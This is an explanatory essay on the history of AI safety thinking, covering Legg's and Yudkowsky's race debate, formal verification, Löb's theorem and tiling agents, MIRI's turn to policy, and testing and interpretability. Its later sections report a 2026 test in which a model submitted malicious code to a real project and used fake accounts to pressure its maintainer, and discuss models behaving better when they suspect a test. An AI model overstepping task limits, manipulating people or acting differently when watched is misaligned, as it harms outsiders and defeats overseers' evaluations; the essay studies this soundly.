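Even if a proof is possible, it might come too late. Legg warned in 2008 that someone else would build AGI first, and he expanded on this in a second comment under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He wrote that Yudkowsky's group was one small group among many, trying to solve a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. Most of the AI researchers Legg talked to about AGI safety thought the idea was nuts. If someone was going to switch on a superintelligent machine, he preferred one that would "only probably kill us" to one whose builders had ignored safety. He therefore wanted to make the first powerful AGI as safe as possible, whether or not anyone could prove it safe.

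Yudkowsky compared the problem to a "sheer blank wall", which is just as hard to climb when time is short. Being safer than one's rivals doesn't help if everyone fails. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, agreed that people facing almost certain doom should use a plan with a known 1% chance of success, but he asked how anyone knew that a given plan had any chance.

A commenter called Yvain asked when a careful group should stop its research and build. Suppose that its AI would turn out well with probability *q* if built now, and that another year of research would raise this to *q* + *d*. Suppose also that a rival will finish within the year with probability *h*, and that the rival's AI would turn out well with probability *r*. Waiting is better if

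(1 − *h*)(*q* + *d*) + *hr* > *q*, or equivalently *d* > *h*(*q* − *r*) / (1 − *h*).

If *h* is 10% and *r* is 1%, a group whose own chance is 10% should wait if it expects to gain more than one percentage point. If its own chance is already 50%, it should wait only for a gain of more than about 5.4 points. Yudkowsky believed that any AI people could then have built had almost no chance of turning out well, so a group would lose almost nothing by waiting. Legg thought that some attention to safety might raise the chance enough to be worth taking. The model can support either man's advice, depending on whose estimate of *q* is used, and neither had a way to measure *q*.

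Yudkowsky was open to a group other than his own institute building the AI. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, he said that the work need not happen "in MIRI's basement". But he had never had much hope of handing a set of results to some random AGI project that was about to destroy the world. The project would need to have worked with far more concern than existing ones from the beginning. The theory would then help only builders who were already careful, and Legg was worried about the others.

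### Acting on an untested theory

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) that an AGI designed to maximise a "Friendly" goal would be extremely dangerous even if the theory behind it arrived in time and experts had checked it. Its builders would be relying on an untested theory in an unprecedented situation, where one mistake could be fatal. He preferred a "tool" AI that works out answers and shows them to people without acting on them, as a map program suggests a route but doesn't drive the car.

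*Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* also objected that, by Yudkowsky's own account, people should treat even mathematical beliefs as uncertain, and that a proof of friendliness is such a belief. Commenters under *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1* asked whether people who try to build a friendly AI and narrowly fail might be more likely than careless builders to create an outcome worse than nothing.

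Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, read a draft of Karnofsky's essay and replied that its complaints were either correct or wrong in ways the institute had not yet explained clearly. He put the complaint about tool AI in the second group. Later that year, Yudkowsky answered it by arguing that a tool that plans how to solve a hard problem has to search through a vast number of plans and rank them by some criterion. If people can't foresee what the top-ranked plan would do, reading it first won't make it safe, so the criterion has to be right. He also denied that Friendly AI meant perfect certainty. He wanted to avoid adding a new chance of failure each time the AI modified itself, and he thought the looser methods people suggested to him had no chance of working.

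This is a good reason to doubt that a tool would be safe, but it does not make the untested theory any safer. The institute later moved some way towards Karnofsky's position. The third challenge in *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* is to make an AI cooperate while its programmers improve it, "given that mistakes in early AI systems are inevitable". Hibbard proposed publishing the design, because proposed proofs often contain errors and he thought open publication was the best way to find them. A large community could also check that the AI met the conditions of the proof.

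### Guaranteed safety and machine-made proofs

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues returned to the physical outcomes that Yudkowsky had set aside. Their approach needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then has to prove that the AI meets the specification in that model, or put an upper limit on the probability that it fails to. The specification can be narrow, requiring, for example, only that an AI running a power grid keep voltage and frequency within certain limits.

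Rice's theorem implies that no verifier can correctly judge every possible program, but a useful verifier does not have to. A programmer could write a program that runs any given verifier on the program's own code, breaks the rule if the verifier approves it, and obeys the rule otherwise. A verifier that never approves a dangerous program must reject this program, even though the rejection makes it harmless. Builders can accept rejecting some harmless programs as long as some useful ones pass.

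In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objected that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody can model or measure the messier parts of the world, such as human bodies, precisely enough for strong guarantees. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, answered critics in January 2025 that modellers can deliberately allow for many possible behaviours where they don't know the exact one. Her answer is convincing for a power grid, whose parts engineers built to known tolerances, but much less so for an AI that advises people or does research. If the model has to allow for everything people might do with the AI's answers, the verifier may be unable to approve any answer.

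Since then AI has made proofs far easier to find. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude ("An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem", in the newsletter Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. The next day the communities around Lean and Mathlib, its shared mathematics library, certified the proof as correct in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026). As with the chip proofs, a program could check what nobody could check by hand. If someone could state precisely what a safe AI must do, a proof millions of lines long would now be within reach.

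The Riemann hypothesis fits on one line: every zero of the zeta function, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part ½. Mathematicians agree on how to state it, though no one has proved it. To trust a machine-checked proof, a reader would have to trust the checker and make sure that this line and the definitions behind it mean what they should.

Nobody has written a formal specification of friendliness. Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but not whether the specification describes the right goal, so it would accept a valid proof that an AI will always try to maximise the number of smiling faces as well as one about human welfare. Suppose a proof has a 0.1% chance of being wrong and its specification has an independent 30% chance. The chance that at least one is wrong is 30.07%, and a perfect proof would reduce it only to 30%.

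For today's most capable AIs, nobody can yet state exactly what even Yudkowsky's more modest proof, the one about intentions, would have to prove. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its aim into the code, but a large neural network acquires whatever aims it has in training, and nobody can yet define formally what it means for the billions of numbers inside it to be "trying" to do something. An AI could suggest definitions and specifications of friendliness, but people would have to judge for themselves whether the formulas matched what they wanted.

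## How did MIRI pursue an exact theory, and what came of it?

Yudkowsky described his long-term research programme as working out a formal theory of how a mind would modify itself, including the part that does the modifying. His 2006 talk belongs to the same line of thought as the mathematics MIRI later published, but no known source says the talk led to it.

For years MIRI did little of this mathematics. In the 2013 conversation about strategy that Open Philanthropy published, Muehlhauser said MIRI had spent most of its history on strategy research, community building and rationality training. MIRI switched to technical research at the start of that year, partly because he thought nobody else would do it. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, wasn't sure that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. He also said the field didn't see reflection, an AI's reasoning about itself,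 as an important problem.

### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) contains MIRI's best-known result on self-modification, which they refined at two workshops with other mathematicians. They studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which then do the same, like a repeating pattern of floor tiles. For an AI's goals to survive its rewrites, each version has to be able to approve the next.

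Suppose an AI controls the gate of a reservoir above a town. Its goal is that the town never floods, and it opens the gate only after proving from a set of axioms, *T*, that this is safe. It considers replacing itself with a faster version that has the same goal, rule and axioms. It can prove from the new version's code that the new version opens the gate only when *T* proves that doing so is safe. To approve the replacement, it still has to infer "this is safe" from "*T* proves that this is safe".

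A person who trusts *T* would readily take that step, but the AI has to prove it in *T*. Under Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, *T* can prove "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*" only if *T* already proves *P*. The AI can therefore trust its successor's proofs only where it could prove the same things itself. It would have to check in advance every decision the successor might make, but a cleverer successor is built to find answers its predecessor can't.

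The proof of the theorem is short. Let □*P* mean "*T* proves *P*", and let *T* include basic arithmetic, so that it can prove statements about its own proofs.

1. Suppose that *T* proves □*P* → *P*.
2. With the technique Gödel used for his incompleteness theorem, construct a sentence *L* that *T* proves equivalent to □*L* → *P*.
3. If *T* proves *L*, then it also proves □*L* → *P*, because the two are equivalent. It also proves □*L*, because it can check its own proof of *L*. Putting these together, it proves *P*. All this reasoning can take place inside *T*, so *T* proves □*L* → □*P*.
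4. Combining this with the supposition in step 1, *T* proves □*L* → *P*.
5. That is equivalent to *L*, so *T* proves *L*, and therefore also □*L*.
6. From □*L* and step 4, *T* proves *P*.

If *P* is the false statement "0 = 1", the theorem implies that a consistent *T* cannot prove its own consistency. This helps to explain the AI's difficulty. The AI can't use *T* to rule out that its axioms are inconsistent, and inconsistent axioms would prove every opening of the gate safe, including one that drowned the town.

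One way around the obstacle is to give each version of the AI weaker axioms than the last. Let *T*₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let *T*₁ add the assumption that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, and so on. An AI that uses *T*₁₀ can approve a successor that uses *T*₉, but after ten rewrites the AI is left with *T*₀ and can't approve another successor this way. This is no use to an AI that may rewrite itself a billion times, and it is undesirable for the AI's reasoning to get weaker with each rewrite.

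Benja Fallenstein, a MIRI researcher, constructed an infinite sequence of sound theories, each of which proves that the next is consistent. Consistency is enough for a goal like preventing floods. Suppose a computer can simulate the world exactly, and the town floods one day. The next theory could prove that the town floods by simulating the world up to that day. If it had also proved that the town never floods, it would contradict itself. So as long as the next theory is consistent, the AI can rely on its proof that the town never floods.

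The argument doesn't work for a goal such as emptying the reservoir *eventually*, because no single day would show that the goal had failed. In 2013 Yudkowsky described how such a goal could trap an AI. If the AI could fully trust its successors and there were no last day, each version could put off the job because it had proved that a later one would do it, and the job would never get done. A theory of self-modification therefore has to prevent too much trust as well as too little. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff thought their technical devices only partly dealt with the underlying puzzle.

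Another possible way around the obstacle is to stop requiring proof. People trust arithmetic without having proved it consistent, and an AI could similarly assign a high probability to its axioms being sound. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. He didn't show that such agents would keep their goals, but *Understanding Trust* sketches basic results of that kind for idealised agents that maximise expected utility. The obstacle therefore weakens the case for making formal proof the standard, but a probabilistic standard would still need a theory, and that theory is at an early stage.

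Löb's theorem also has a constructive use. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. If there is a proof that both cooperate, both will find it and cooperate. *T* can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it proves that they do cooperate. MIRI's publication list includes several papers on this idea, one of which extends the theorem to agents with limited memory and speed. This work advanced game theory, but it didn't bring anyone much closer to specifying a friendly goal.

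### Uncertainty, and agents inside the world

An AI that doesn't rely on proof needs another way to reason about mathematical facts it hasn't worked out. A formula may determine the trillionth digit of a number, but an AI without the time to calculate it can only assign a probability to each possible digit. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help much, because it assumes that the reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.

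*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI, gave the first broadly satisfying solution. Its algorithm sets prices in an imaginary market where a share pays one dollar if a mathematical statement turns out to be true, so the price works as a probability. No trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits in this market while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and his colleagues showed that many of the properties one would want follow from this one condition. The prices become consistent with one another in the limit, and they reflect patterns among statements long before anyone proves the statements. If no efficient strategy can distinguish a number's digits from random ones, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles at about ten cents.

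The algorithm is far too slow to run on any serious problem, and most of its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no stated limit on how long that is. It also produces only beliefs, so an AI would still need a goal and a rule for choosing actions to achieve it.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Garrabrant, set out what was still missing. AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal, stands outside its environment, like a person playing a video game. A real AI is part of the world it reasons about, so it is too small to hold a complete model of that world, and it or something else might change its parts. Demski and Garrabrant sorted the puzzles this raises into four groups: how such an agent should make decisions, how it should model a world that contains it, how it can trust its successors, and how it can keep its own parts from working against it. The Löbian obstacle belongs with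 the puzzles about successors. The paper made the questions much clearer but left most of them open.

MIRI researchers also studied machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to do well on examples or tasks. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), a paper on the institute's list, argued that training may produce a network that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, and that this goal may differ from the one it was trained on. If so, even builders with a perfect specification of the goal would need a way to make the network pursue it, and the mathematics of tiling agents doesn't provide one.

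### From theorems to a campaign

In 2017 MIRI began new research directions, most of which it kept private for fear of speeding up the arrival of AGI. At the end of 2020 it reported limited progress on them and said that its research leaders were looking for more promising paths. Its publication list, which leaves out unpublished work, also shrank, from twelve articles for 2016 to three for 2020 and 2021 together and none for 2022 or 2023.

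Yudkowsky was blunter in a September 2021 online discussion, whose transcript MIRI published. He called the situation "incredibly grim" and attributed this mainly to technical difficulties. He expected that even if the leading AI companies cooperated, others would build AGI three months to two years after them, and he thought making a powerful AI safe in that time was too hard. When asked what other researchers should do, he said he was "not sure what to try". He had a few ideas to test in machine learning, but he wanted a closed project with people he could trust and didn't know how to set one up.

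One participant asked whether making the public afraid of AI research might slow it down. Yudkowsky was sceptical. He asked what the point of a delay of three months or two years would be "if we all die at the end", and worried that governments might respond by racing to build AGI themselves. Yet in January 2024 MIRI announced that it had shifted its priorities during 2023 towards policy and public communication, and it now called for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. All seven articles on its list from 2024 and 2025 are about policy or the evidence policymakers would need, such as what safety tests can establish and how countries could check that others were keeping an agreement.

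In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, explained to the general public the case for a halt. They argued that companies grow modern AIs rather than design them. Engineers write the program that adjusts a network's billions of numbers during training, but they don't choose the numbers and mostly don't know what the numbers do. The book returned to Yudkowsky's 2006 comparison with alchemy, and one chapter is called "An Alchemy, Not a Science".

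Yudkowsky changed his advice but kept his premise. By 2025 the field had gone in another direction, MIRI had not found a design that builders could understand, and he wanted everyone to stop. MIRI's failure is some evidence of how hard an exact theory is to develop, but only a few dozen people ever worked on it. That failure also doesn't make the alternative any safer, since a method can be inadequate even if nobody has found a better one.

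### Testing and correcting

AI companies went ahead without an exact theory. They train a network, test how it behaves, train away the faults they find, and add safeguards and monitoring for the faults they miss. Yudkowsky had argued about this approach in the 2013 conversation, whose participants included Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Amodei asked whether an AI would really be dangerous just because it had a learned visual system that nobody understood. Yudkowsky was fairly comfortable with learned perception. He became nervous when a system learned policies for action, and much more nervous when those policies could control how the system modified itself.

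When Steinhardt suggested that Yudkowsky didn't trust statistical guarantees at all, Yudkowsky replied that he trusted them to hold exactly as stated. If someone drew a thousand good items from a barrel, with every draw independent and from the same distribution, he would trust the next one to have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being bad. He would have been happy with a 99.99999% chance that a Friendly AI would work. But he didn't believe that testing could establish even a 90% chance for a superintelligence, because it would operate in circumstances that no test had covered.

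An incident in July 2026 showed how this can matter even for AIs that are not superintelligent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, asked Anthropic's model Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The attack did no real-world harm.

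To find out why this happened, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, went back to the moment before Mythos 5 submitted the code. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either let the model carry on in a simulation or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task. When asked, the model usually answered after about four edits that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but in the simulation it still attacked in every run with sixteen edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs.

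Mythos 5 often justified its actions by claiming, on poor evidence, that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though human programmers use such assistants too. The investigators suspected that Mythos 5's safety training had carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. Five of the other six models they tested also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

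In 2006, Hibbard expected that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn what humans meant. Mythos 5 could often tell what people meant but acted otherwise. Yudkowsky's side can fairly cite this as an example of the gap between knowing what people want and doing it. It doesn't show that the model had a hidden goal of its own, or that training can't close the gap.

Defenders of testing can point out that the institute caught the behaviour, and that researchers then learned a good deal about its causes by changing one part of the situation at a time. This is close to the systematic experiment Loosemore recommended at the 2006 workshop. The defenders can also cite Anthropic's newer models, which attacked less, and Opus 5.5 didn't attack at all in the replays.

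Part of the improvement may be an illusion, however, because the newer Anthropic models also more often generated statements that they might be in a test. Järviniemi and colleagues thought this might explain some of Opus 5.5's good behaviour. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested made the difference. Not every company's models improved. In the simulations reported in UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than two of the company's earlier models.

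Test results can be misleading if a model responds differently to situations that look like tests. Suppose that a model attacks 20% of the time when a situation looks real to it, and never when it looks like a test. If 10% of trials look like tests to the model, testers will measure an attack rate of 18%. If 90% look like tests to a later version, they will measure 2%, although its behaviour in real situations hasn't changed. In Yudkowsky's terms, the tests and the real world are no longer draws from the same barrel. But testers can try to measure how often trials look like tests to the model and make their simulations more realistic, so testing still has some value.

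Researchers could get round this difficulty if they could tell from a network's internal workings what it was going to do. This is one aim of interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks. At its most ambitious, it would give builders after training some of the understanding that Yudkowsky wanted them to have before. Anthropic's team spent years trying to break networks down into understandable components and explain how these work together. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that by December 2026 a complete account had proved difficult and the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety within six to eighteen months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

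The partial tools are already useful. Lindsey's team can translate some of a network's internal activity into text, and Anthropic uses monitors based on such methods in its working systems. These tools matter more as models get better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, because monitors that read the written reasoning then have less to check. But Lindsey said the tools were not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

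Some researchers still seek fuller explanations. The interpretability company Goodfire argued in 2026 that a network's individual units, its neurons, are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that, in Goodfire's work, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of network raised its prediction error by only 2.9%, and most neurons seemed to have a single role. These results are encouraging, but nobody outside the leading companies knows whether they hold for those companies' unpublished designs.
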